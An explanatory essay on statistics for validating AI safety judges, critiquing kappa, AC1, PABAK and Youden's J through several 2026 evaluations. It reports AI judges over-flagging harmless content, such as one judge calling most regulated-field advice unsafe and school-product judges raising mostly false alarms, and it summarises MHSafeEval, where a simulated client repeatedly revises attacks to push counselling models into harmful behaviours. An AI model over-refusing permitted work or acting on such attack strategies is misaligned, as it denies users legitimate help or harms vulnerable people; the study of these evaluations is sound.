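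The reference passes 99 percent of the responses and the judge passes 94.15 percent, so chance agreement is 0.99 × 0.9415 + 0.01 × 0.0585 = 0.933. Kappa is (0.9495 − 0.9327) / (1 − 0.9327) = 0.25. If half of the responses were harmful, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same judge would have a kappa of 0.85.

The table gives the judge's results at three prevalences. The last column is for a judge that never flags anything. AC1, PABAK and J are alternatives to kappa discussed below.

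| | 50% harmful | 5% harmful | 1% harmful | Never flags, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| PABAK | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Correct flags | 95% | 49% | 15% | no flags |

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this drop in 1990 as the first of two paradoxes of kappa. *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment*, a paper about classifying satellite images, quotes them as saying that when chance agreement is large, the correction can turn a relatively high observed agreement into a relatively low kappa.

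Kappa drops mostly because the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when harm is rare. When half the responses are harmful, the judge raises one false alarm for every 18 correct flags. When 1 percent are harmful, it raises more than five false alarms for every correct flag. When harm is rare, kappa is close to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 0.26 at 1 percent.

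Kappa can be high even when harm is rare, provided the false-alarm rate is small compared with the prevalence. The judge's false-alarm rate of 5 percent is five times the prevalence of 1 percent. If it passed 99.9 percent of harmless responses instead of 95 percent, 90 percent of its flags would be correct and kappa would be 0.90.

The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two judges use the labels at different rates. For example, two pairs of judges might each agree on 70 of 100 responses. In the first pair, each judge calls 50 responses harmful, and they agree on 35 of these. Chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. In the second pair, one judge calls 65 responses harmful and the other calls 35 harmful, all of them among those 65. Chance agreement is then 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455, and kappa is 0.45.

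The two judges in the second pair would report harm rates of 65 and 35 percent for the same model, yet this pair has the higher kappa. Different marginals lower chance agreement, which raises kappa for the same observed agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which pools the marginals, is about 0.40 for both pairs.

### Six AI judges on advice and violence

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) contains real scores for both rare and common labels. Canada's National Research Council ran the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a co-author from IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator.

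One set of 300 prompts asks for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether a named person should get a loan. Another set of 56 prompts covers violence, self-harm, crime and other overt harms. GPT-4o mini answered them all, and Google Translate put the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

Six AI judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The questions were whether the response was safe, was helpful, was a refusal, gave enough warnings, explained its decision and handled cultural details properly. The study had no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

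The table shows the English results. Percent agreement is averaged over pairs of judges, and alpha is computed over all six judges. The "rarer label" columns are estimates derived from agreement and alpha. With two labels, alpha is 1 − (1 − agreement) / De, where the expected disagreement De is 2s(1 − s) and s is the share of the rarer label. Readers can therefore roughly estimate s for any two-label evaluation that reports both agreement and alpha.

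| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Advice: rarer label | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha | Violence: rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.2% | 95.5% | 0.90 | 35% |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 15% | 92.0% | 0.60 | 11% |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 7% | 90.2% | 0.78 | 34% |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 12% | 80.6% | 0.52 | 28% |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 47% | 77.2% | 0.52 | 39% |
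| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 10% | 53.8% | 0.03 | 39% |

Refusal on the advice prompts is the clearest case of skew. GPT-4o mini almost never refused to give advice, so nearly every label is "no". The judges agree 99.8 percent of the time, but alpha is only 0.40. Alpha is higher for explanation, even though the judges agree only 77 percent of the time there.

A single response could produce such an alpha. If all six judges say "no" for 299 responses and three say "yes" for the remaining one, alpha is 0.40. It rises to 0.60 if a fourth judge also says "yes", and falls to zero if only one does. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report alphas for refusal that range from 0.05 in Telugu to 0.60 in Arabic and Hindi, with agreement above 99 percent in every language. Differences like these may result from only a few verdicts, so they are no basis for ranking languages or judges.

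For the safety of advice, however, alpha is slightly below zero. Skew can't be the main reason, since the safety labels for the violence prompts are about equally skewed and have an alpha of 0.60. Percent agreement is also much lower, at 74 percent against 92.

Most of the disagreement involves one judge. Averaged over the six languages, Haiku agrees with the other judges on 45 percent of the safety labels for advice. The published averages imply that the other five agree with each other on about 93 percent. Haiku called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields.

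Haiku may have followed the instructions more closely than the other five judges. The prompt's examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can have negative consequences. Only Haiku usually applied this clause, so a majority vote of the six would have overruled it.

The other five judges agree with each other 93 percent of the time, but their average kappa is still below 0.1 because they call nearly all the advice safe and rarely pick the same exceptions. When GPT-4o mini judges its own answers, its labels agree perfectly across the six languages, but its alpha is undefined, which happens only if it gave every response the same label.

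One example in the study also shows Gemini's inconsistency without any coefficient. GPT-4o mini predicted a named woman's credit score as 700 to 750, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini labelled the English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe because of the missing disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

When the judges rate cultural sensitivity on the violence prompts, they agree only 54 percent of the time and use both labels often, so the alpha of 0.03 clearly reflects disagreement.

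Vishnubhotla and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite each English advice answer in ten ways, and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict on all versions. On safety, four of the judges agreed with themselves 97.5 to 98.9 percent of the time, but their alphas were 0.08 for Command-A, 0.13 for GPT-4o mini, 0.49 for Llama and 0.63 for Gemma.

By the calculation above, Gemma used its rarer label for about 2.5 percent of the answers and tended to use it for several versions of the same answer. Command-A used its rarer label for about 1 percent and hardly ever kept it when an answer was reworded. Alpha can distinguish these two judges despite the extreme skew, but percent agreement can't. Some changes of verdict may have been justified, since some rewrites made the answer more cautious or more enthusiastic.

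### Replacing kappa with AC1 or PABAK

Critics of kappa think a score of 0.25 is absurd for a judge that catches nine in ten harmful responses and passes nineteen in twenty harmless ones. The statistician Kilem Gwet blamed the way kappa estimates chance agreement and, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), proposed a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable alternative. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two judges' rates of saying "harmful". As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, this can never exceed 0.5. Gwet reasoned that judges guess only on difficult items, and that heavily skewed labels suggest few items are difficult.

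The two coefficients therefore move in opposite directions as harm gets rarer. For the constructed judge at 1 percent harm, π is 0.034, which gives a chance agreement of 0.07 under AC1, compared with 0.93 under kappa. The resulting AC1 is 0.95.

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement for two labels at 0.5, regardless of how often each judge uses each label, so it equals twice the observed agreement, minus 1. It only rescales percent agreement, so it adds nothing for a reader who already has that figure.

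Both coefficients solve the first paradox, but they give a higher score to the judge that never flags anything than to the judge that catches 90 percent of the harm. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the judge that flags nothing has an AC1 of 0.99 and a PABAK of 0.98. Two judges who each flag one response in a hundred at random have an AC1 of 0.98. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario in which the two raters agree only on the common label. Kappa is negative in that scenario, while AC1 stays very close to percent agreement.

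*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the 1977 scale of labels from "slight" to "almost perfect" is inappropriate for AC1.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tests the effect of telling AI judges to ignore citations and source labels in the answers they compare. Two people checked the test pairs. For these human labels, the paper reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of Cohen's kappa, because kappa "is known to collapse on prevalence-skewed agreement".

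In one set of 200 pairs, the two annotators gave the same label to 184, a raw agreement of 92 percent. PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.918. But 183 of the 184 matches are for the label "equivalent". The annotators agreed on a different label for only one pair, and they disagreed on 16. If "equivalent" was one of the two labels in each disagreement, kappa is at most about 0.1.

This is less damaging than it looks, because the set was meant to supply equivalent pairs, and both annotators called 183 of the 200 equivalent. It would be damaging if the annotators' job had been to find the exceptions, which is what a safety judge has to do.

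In another set, the annotators agreed on all 100 pairs and gave 91 of them the same label. These labels are skewed too, but kappa is exactly 1. Because Zhao and colleagues left out kappa, readers can't see the probable weakness in the first set or the perfect score in the second.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also rejects kappa but suggests reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both judges give that label, divided by the total number of times the two judges use it. The constructed judge at 1 percent has a negative agreement of 0.97 and a positive agreement of 180 / (100 + 585) = 0.26. For the judge that never flags, the values are 0.995 and 0. Unlike AC1, these two numbers show that agreement is high on negatives and low on positives, and they require no assumption about chance agreement.

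### When a low kappa is about the sample

Defenders of kappa reply that a low value on skewed data is correct. If 99 percent of the responses are harmless, a judge can reach 99 percent agreement by labeling them all harmless without reading any, and the few harmful responses provide little evidence of whether a judge does better. Suppose an evaluator validates the constructed judge on 1,000 responses at a prevalence of 1 percent, so that only 10 are harmful. If the judge catches 9, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent.

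Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue in *Reliability without Validity* that anyone validating an AI judge should report kappa or alpha as the headline figure. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three public benchmarks, where the judges chose the better of two responses. The benchmarks concern the general quality and correctness of answers more than safety.

One of their benchmarks, RewardBench, shows that the sample alone can determine kappa. Its standard loader for this kind of test puts the better response first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge has a kappa of exactly zero, however good it is. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The zeros correctly showed that the original order couldn't distinguish a good judge from one that always answers "A", but they weren't evidence that the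 judges were bad. The remedy was to change the sample rather than the coefficient.

Their best-known result needs more careful interpretation. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, the judges' exact agreement with the experts was 79 to 85 percent, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, which was 34 to 41 points lower for each judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since the possible labels are "A", "B" and "tie".

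Chance agreement of one third can't produce a gap that large. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.51. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Exact agreement leaves out comparisons the experts called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap would then come from the judges' poor handling of ties. On RewardBench, which has only two labels and no ties, the average gap is about 10 points, close to what the chance correction alone would produce.

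The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it. Exact agreement is still unsuitable as the main reported figure, but the 34-to-41-point gap doesn't measure how much chance inflates exact agreement.

Norman and colleagues also measured how well each judge agrees with itself when it scores the same items again. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992. Yet when the researchers presented the pairs in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half of the time. Chance correction doesn't catch this bias, because a judge that reliably repeats its mistakes has a high alpha with itself.

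### Youden's J and the precision problem

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, reject kappa for a different reason. If the reference labels are the truth, they argue, the evaluator needs to know how accurate the judge is, and correcting for chance is irrelevant. They recommend Youden's J, which comes from diagnostic testing:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

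Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. J is 0 for a judge that flags at random or never flags, and it doesn't change with prevalence if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The constructed judge has a J of 0.85 in every column of the first table.

Their main argument starts from what evaluations use judges for, which is often to compare the harm rates of several models. If a model's true harm rate is x, the judge reports

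y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The difference between two models' reported rates is J times the difference between their true rates, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference. For true rates of 1 and 2 percent, the reported rates with the constructed judge are 5.85 and 6.70 percent. They differ by 0.85 percentage points, which is 85 percent of the true difference.

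This is correct but leaves out the noise. The second model is twice as harmful as the first, but the judge's figures make it look only about 15 percent worse. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the averages, but the false alarms still add noise.

A second judge that catches 85 percent of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one also has a J of 0.85. To detect the difference between the two models with the same confidence, an evaluator would need nearly five times as many responses with the first judge as with the second. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the first judge has a precision of 15 percent and a kappa of 0.25, while the second has a precision of 100 percent and a kappa of 0.92. J does not distinguish between these judges, even for the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind.

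One of their own examples shows the same tension. On 1,000 responses with a violation rate of 8.3 percent, Judge A catches 63 of 83 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so they call A the better judge and say that choosing by accuracy or F1 would have wrongly selected B. Kappa, which they don't report here, is also higher for B, at 0.42 against 0.38. A is the better choice if missing a violation would do serious harm, and B may be better if people must read every flagged response. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity, but with eleven harmless responses for every harmful one, a point of specificity represents eleven times as many responses.

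They also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used each statistic to choose, from three judges, the one that would rank five models best. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75 percent of the time, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) 71 percent, accuracy 68 percent and F1 62 percent. This supports J over the other three statistics, but the simulations didn't include kappa. The simulated models had violation rates spread evenly between 1 and 50 percent, so few of the scenarios involved rare harm. The judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates were uniformly random, which makes about half of the judges worse than guessing.

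A simple change to the constructed judge can lower J but raise precision. Suppose the judge reads each response twice, makes independent errors and flags the response only if it would have done so on both readings. Sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.81, and the false-alarm rate drops from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. J falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81, so an evaluator who selected judges by J would reject the change. At a prevalence of 1 percent, though, the change raises precision from 15 to about 77 percent and kappa from 0.25 to 0.79.

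### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, made a change of this kind. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes MagicSchool's 21 AI judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis, discriminatory framing or a response that breaks off. Human analysts read the flags and decide whether the product needs to change.

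Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI judge failed to confirm 94 percent of those flags. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate dropped from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the product's accuracy hadn't changed.

The team rewrote the instructions so that judges would flag only clear and serious failures, and chose the best model for each judge. Most of the judges now score each response up to five times and flag it only if every run flags it. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 and correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision increased from 0.6 to 49 percent.

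The 21 judges gave 52,122 verdicts, and before the redesign 3,978 of them were false flags. If the judges missed no real failures, percent agreement with the truth was about 92 percent and AC1 was about 0.92, but kappa was about 0.01. After the redesign, on the same assumption, percent agreement was about 99.9 percent and kappa was about 0.66. An evaluator who looked only at percent agreement or AC1 would have had little reason to suspect that more than 99 percent of the original flags were wrong.

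J is harder to estimate because it depends on the failures that the judges missed, and nobody checked the passed cases for these. The old judges' J was 0.92 if they missed none, but at most 0.48 if they missed the 19 additional failures that the new judges found. Precision takes much less work to measure when failures are rare, because it requires checking only the flagged cases.

The improvement in precision is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, so the first audit may have dismissed some correct flags. It also tuned and tested the judges on the same benchmark. And it changed the instructions, the models and the number of runs together, so the effect of the repeated runs alone is unknown. That effect may be smaller than in the constructed example, because repeated runs of one model tend to repeat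 its errors. Norman and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.94 between repeated runs on MT-Bench.

Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 blatant failures to check that the redesigned, stricter judges still caught serious ones, and the judges flagged them all. Each judge was tested on 12 to 79 failures, and with only 12, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 73.5 percent. The set contained no moderate or borderline failures, which a unanimous rule is most likely to miss. The team accepts that risk for a queue that guides product changes, but says the rule would be wrong for moderation that has to stop harmful content before a student sees it.

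## Health evaluations that test agreement on harm and on severity

Evaluations of medical and mental health advice often grade how severe a harm is as well as detecting it. A clumsy reply to a person in distress is a failure, but a reply that talks them out of calling an ambulance is far worse. An evaluation that publishes such grades needs evidence that its AI judge assigns them properly. Two evaluations from 2026 used graded scales, but one of them reduced its scale to a yes-or-no label before checking the judge. A third used only yes-or-no questions.

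### MHSafeEval

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight AI models behave as counsellors. GPT-4o mini plays a client and tries to draw the model under test into one of 28 harmful behaviours, such as making clients doubt their own perceptions or encouraging them to depend on the counsellor. GPT-4o mini also scores the dialogue from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counts as a successful attack. If the score is 1, it revises the client's strategy and tries again, up to five times. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 91 to almost 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

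To validate the judge, two experts read 100 dialogues and decided whether each was harmful. Lee and colleagues dropped the dialogues on which an expert was neutral and converted the judge's scores to yes-or-no labels, using the same cut at 2. They compared these labels with each expert's verdicts, and then with a stricter reference that apparently counts a dialogue as harmful only if both experts did. The counts below are reconstructed and reproduce all the published percentages and kappas.

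| | First expert | Second expert | Both experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and reference: harmful | 75 | 63 | 59 |
| Only the judge: harmful | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Only the reference: harmful | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge and reference: harmless | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity | 91.5% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| F1 | 92.6% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
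| F1 if the judge always said "harmful" | 94.8% | 85.4% | 83.8% |

Average sensitivity, which the paper calls recall, is 94 percent, and average F1 is 89 percent. Lee and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, although the kappas are only "fair" on the 1977 scale.

F1 is high because it ignores the dialogues that the judge and the expert both call harmless. It equals 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* counts the dialogues that both call harmful and *b* and *c* count the two kinds of mismatch. The attacks had made most of these dialogues harmful, so *a* would be large for almost any judge that flags freely. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have an average F1 of 88.0 percent, compared with 88.7 percent for the real judge. Its F1 against the first expert would be higher than the real judge's.

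Kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. The judge and the first expert agree on 79 of 91 dialogues, but they would agree on about 73 by chance, given how often each calls a dialogue harmful. Kappa is therefore about 6/18, or one third. The judge's weakness is low specificity. It passes only 4 of the 9 dialogues that the first expert calls harmless, and 9 of the 23 that the second expert calls harmless.

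The small number of harmless dialogues partly explains the low kappas. If the judge had rated harmless one more of the nine dialogues that the first expert rated harmless, their kappa would have been 0.41 instead of 0.33.

The other is that the experts disagreed with each other. Both gave a verdict on 86 dialogues, and both called 62 of these harmful. The other 24 each had at least one verdict of harmless. The first expert called at most 9 dialogues harmless and the second at most 23, so they agreed on at most 8 harmless ones. Their kappa was therefore at most 0.41, so the AI judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts could have agreed with each other.

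Even so, false alarms matter more than usual in this evaluation, because the system keeps revising an attack until the judge gives a score of 2 or more. If a judge wrongly flagged half of all harmless dialogues, independently each time, 98 percent of attacks on a harmless counsellor would count as successes after the first attempt and five revisions. The real effect is probably much smaller, since the judge scored only 1.4 percent of GPT-3.5's dialogues at 2 or more when Lee and colleagues used another attack method. But success rates rose from between 53 and 87 percent on the first attempt to between 91 and almost 100 percent after revisions, and repeated chances for false alarms may explain part of that rise.

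Comparison with a second AI judge gives further reason to doubt the yes-or-no label. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored the same 2,955 counsellor replies as GPT-4o mini, and the two judges' yes-or-no labels matched on about 53 percent of them. Agreement ranged from 41 percent for replies by Llama 3.1 to 62 percent for those by Gemini 2.5. Lee and colleagues made this comparison to check whether GPT-4o mini favours models from its own developer, and found no sign that it does. But the judges disagreed so often that the success rates could look quite different under another judge.

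### What the validation says about severity

Lee and colleagues conclude that their severity rubric "captures clinically meaningful distinctions in counselor harm" that align well with expert judgment. The validation weakly supports this for the distinction between a score of 1 and any higher score. It provides no evidence about the distinctions between 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the experts never graded severity and the cut merged those levels. Shuffling the scores among all the dialogues that the judge scored 2 or more would leave every agreement figure in the validation unchanged.

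For each of the seven categories of harm, the paper describes example replies at levels 2, 3 and 4, and reports that experts found the level-4 reply the most severe. This suggests that the rubric's descriptions make sense to clinicians, but a few selected examples can't show how often the judge applies those descriptions correctly.

Two nearly identical examples also have different severity scores. In both, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor answers that some people prefer natural approaches. One table lists the exchange at severity 4, and another lists it at severity 2. This may be an error in preparing the tables, or the small differences in wording may have mattered. In either case, the validation could not have detected the discrepancy, because it treated both scores as "harmful".

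Lee and colleagues could have learned something about severity from the experts' yes-or-no verdicts by reporting the share of dialogues that the experts called harmful at each of the judge's five levels. A steady rise from level 1 to level 5 would mean that the scores contain some information that the cut discards. If the share was the same at level 2 as at level 5, there would be little reason to trust the higher levels.

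### How a cut changes agreement

A five-level scale can be cut into yes-or-no labels at four points, and each cut gives its own prevalence and kappa. A disagreement counts only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut. If the cut is between 1 and 2, scores of 1 and 2 count as complete disagreement, while scores of 2 and 5 count as complete agreement. A cut can therefore exaggerate small disagreements and hide large ones. Some mismatches in *MHSafeEval* may be dialogues that the judge scored 2 and the experts considered just about acceptable.

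Linear weighted kappa combines all the cuts. Two scores that are three levels apart have three cuts between them, so the linear distance between two scores is the number of cuts that separate them. Adding up the disagreements at every cut gives the total linear disagreement, and the same is true of the disagreement expected by chance. It follows that

linear weighted kappa = Σ e(k) × kappa(k) / Σ e(k)

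where kappa(k) is Cohen's kappa for the labels produced by cut k, and e(k) is the disagreement expected by chance at that cut. Linear weighted kappa is an average of the kappas at all the cuts, in which a cut that splits the responses more evenly gets more weight. Validating a judge at one cut tests only one of these kappas.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, includes a small confusion matrix that shows how much the kappas can differ. Two AI models graded facts as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the study used the lower grade when they disagreed. A clinician then graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' grades.

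| | Clinician: critical | Clinician: supporting | Clinician: peripheral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models: critical | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| AI models: supporting | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| AI models: peripheral | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |

The linear weighted kappa is 0.63. Separating peripheral facts from the rest gives 95 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.88, while separating critical facts from the rest gives 75 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.39. The disagreement expected by chance is almost equal for the two splits, at 0.40 and 0.41, so the weighted kappa falls about halfway between their kappas.

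The main problem is that the clinician downgraded four of the seven facts that the models rated critical. If the study had validated only the lower cut, as *MHSafeEval* did, it would have reported 0.88 and missed this. Among the 14 facts that neither the clinician nor the models rated peripheral, kappa is only 0.29. All of these values are very uncertain because there are so few facts, and the study's 95 percent interval for the weighted kappa runs from 0.32 to 0.86. But the study published the whole matrix, so readers can see where the disagreement is.

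The meaning of a cut also depends on the levels on either side of it. In *MHSafeEval*, the judge's instructions label a score of 1 "Completely Safe" and a score of 2 "Minimal Concern", but the detailed rubric in the same instructions describes mild faults at level 1, such as introducing inaccurate information. Some replies that an expert could reasonably call harmful would therefore get a 1 from a judge that follows the rubric and a 2 from a judge that follows the labels. The evaluation would count a dialogue scored 2 as a clinically significant failure, even though that score is labeled "Minimal Concern". Two judges could disagree at the cut just because they resolved this contradiction differently.

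### Separate coefficients for presence and severity

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, kept the full severity scale and asked whether further training on medical material makes small models safer for patients. Three general models and three medical models each answered 200 real patient questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5) checked the answers for six kinds of risky language. For each kind, a judge decided whether it was present and scored its severity from 0 (no potential harm) to 5 (potentially life-threatening). For example, telling a patient to try a saline rinse scores 1, while telling them to stop their insulin scores 5.

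Doshi reports Krippendorff's alpha separately for presence, with the nominal distance, and for severity, with the ordinal distance.

| Kind of language | Alpha, presence | Alpha, severity |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 0.702 | 0.708 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.644 | 0.659 |
| Drugs not to combine | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| Instructions about treatment | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| Overconfident assertions | 0.269 | 0.305 |
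| High-alert medications | 0.186 | 0.193 |

The severity alpha for the highest score across all six kinds is 0.48.

In all six rows of the table, alpha is slightly higher for severity than for presence. For overconfident assertions and high-alert medications, the judges disagree a great deal about whether the problem is present at all. These results don't fit the view that judges readily agree on what is harmful and disagree only about how harmful it is.

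The gap between the two alphas is largest for overconfident assertions, at 0.305 against 0.269. Doshi suggests that the judges disagree about the threshold for detecting an assertion, but "broadly agree on its severity" when they agree that one is present. Disagreement about the threshold is plausible, but the two alphas don't show that the judges agree on severity in those cases.

The severity alpha almost certainly includes the answers that judges scored 0. Both columns are based on the same 1,200 answers, and the average severity scores include zeros. For example, Gemini's average score for overconfidence in Llama 3.1's answers is 0.23. The lowest score for an assertion that is present is 1, so Gemini must have scored at least 77 percent of these answers 0. As with the coin-tossing judge above, shared zeros can raise ordinal alpha even if the judges don't agree at all about severity. The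 severity column is therefore largely a second measurement of presence, which would explain why the two columns are so similar.

Answers that only one judge flags can also push the severity alpha above the presence alpha, if the flags have low scores. Suppose that two judges score 200 answers. Both give a 0 to 108 of them. On another 64 answers, one judge gives a 1 and the other a 0, with each judge giving the 1 on 32. Both flag the remaining 28, but each chooses a 2 or a 3 at random with equal odds, and they match on 14.

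The presence alpha is 0.24 and the ordinal severity alpha is 0.45, although the judges agree no better than chance on the severity of the 28 answers that both flag. Severity alpha is higher because a 0 against a 1 is a smaller disagreement than the average disagreement between a 0 and a higher score under random pairing. The judges in this example disagree about presence only in mild cases, which is useful to know but isn't agreement about severity among harmful items.

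Doshi released the scoring data, so other researchers can make the missing comparison by computing alpha only on answers that at least two judges flagged, using only those judges' scores. This may leave few answers for rare problems, but it would still be more informative than the present severity column, whose values could be nearly the same whether or not the judges agreed on severity.

The disagreement over presence already affects one of the paper's main findings, that some medical training makes models more overconfident. The judges gave these average severity scores to overconfident assertions by Mistral, a general model, and BioMistral, its medical counterpart.

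| Judge | Mistral | BioMistral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 0.64 | +0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.07 | 1.01 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 | +0.28 |

GPT-4o mini gives the same Mistral answers about four times the average severity that Gemini does. Its ratings show no significant difference between the two models, while the other judges' ratings show that the medical one is more overconfident. In a second pair of models, the ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini show a significant increase, and Claude's don't. Doshi treats the direction as reliable because at least two judges support it in each pair. That is reasonable for these two pairs, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of judge. There are no clinicians' ratings yet, so the comparison can't show which judge is right.

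### Seven questions about psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) asked seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with delusions or hallucinations, such as whether the reply fails to suggest professional help and whether it embellishes the delusion. They avoided a severity scale because an earlier study of mental health chatbots had found very little agreement between AI judges and people on a 10-point scale, and they thought the scale and its broad criteria might be the cause.

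The study adapted 16 user messages from published clinical cases and collected a reply to each from four models. Two people answered the seven questions for all 64 replies, giving 448 verdicts each. Their kappa was 0.80, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion to reach a consensus. Clinicians had helped write the questions, but the two raters had no clinical training.

Kappa with this consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2, an average of 0.66. For individual questions, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi on one question to 1.00 for Gemini on whether the reply fails to suggest professional help. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 overall, 0.97 on the professional help question and 0.34 on whether the reply embellishes the delusion.

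The overall values hide this weakness on an important question. Reese and colleagues give an example of the failures they want to catch, in which a user believed that green shadows were trying to steal their powers. Llama advised the user to create a protective barrier and said that the powers were a gift. The majority vote agrees least with people on a question that should catch this reply, which clearly embellishes the delusion. The value of 0.34 is also imprecise, because it is based on only 64 replies. If about a third of them embellish a delusion, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

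Pooling the questions can also raise kappa above what the judge achieves on any of them. For example, the reference answer might be "yes" for 90 percent of replies on one question and 10 percent on another. A judge that answers "yes" at random at those same rates agrees with the reference on 82 percent of replies for each question, and its kappa is 0 on both. After pooling, half of the judge's answers and half of the reference answers are "yes". Chance agreement drops from 0.82 to 0.50, and kappa becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

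The judge gets this credit for knowing which question usually has the answer "yes", without reading the replies. The real judges clearly did better, since their lowest kappa on a single question was 0.34. But if the rate of "yes" answers varied between the seven questions, part of the pooled kappa of 0.66 reflects those differences. Averaging the seven kappas would avoid this problem but still hide their range.

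Judges can give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and still disagree about severity. The question about embellishment covers anything in the reply "at any point", so even the mildest embellishment counts as "yes". Its instructions give two examples that should both count. One tells users to stay vigilant and use their powers against their enemies. The other merely says that the feeling of being watched can be distressing, when the user hadn't mentioned being watched. Two judges that answer "yes" to both agree perfectly, even if one considers the second reply trivial and the other considers it dangerous.

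### Which designs could detect disagreement about severity

Of these three evaluations, only Doshi's collected the data needed to detect disagreement about severity, because several judges graded the same answers on the same scale. Its published severity alpha doesn't isolate that disagreement, but a further calculation on the same scores could. Doshi's design couldn't show whether the judges' grades are correct, which would require people to use the scale as well. In *MHSafeEval*'s human validation, only the AI judge graded severity, so there were no other grades to compare with its own. Reese and colleagues have no severity grades.

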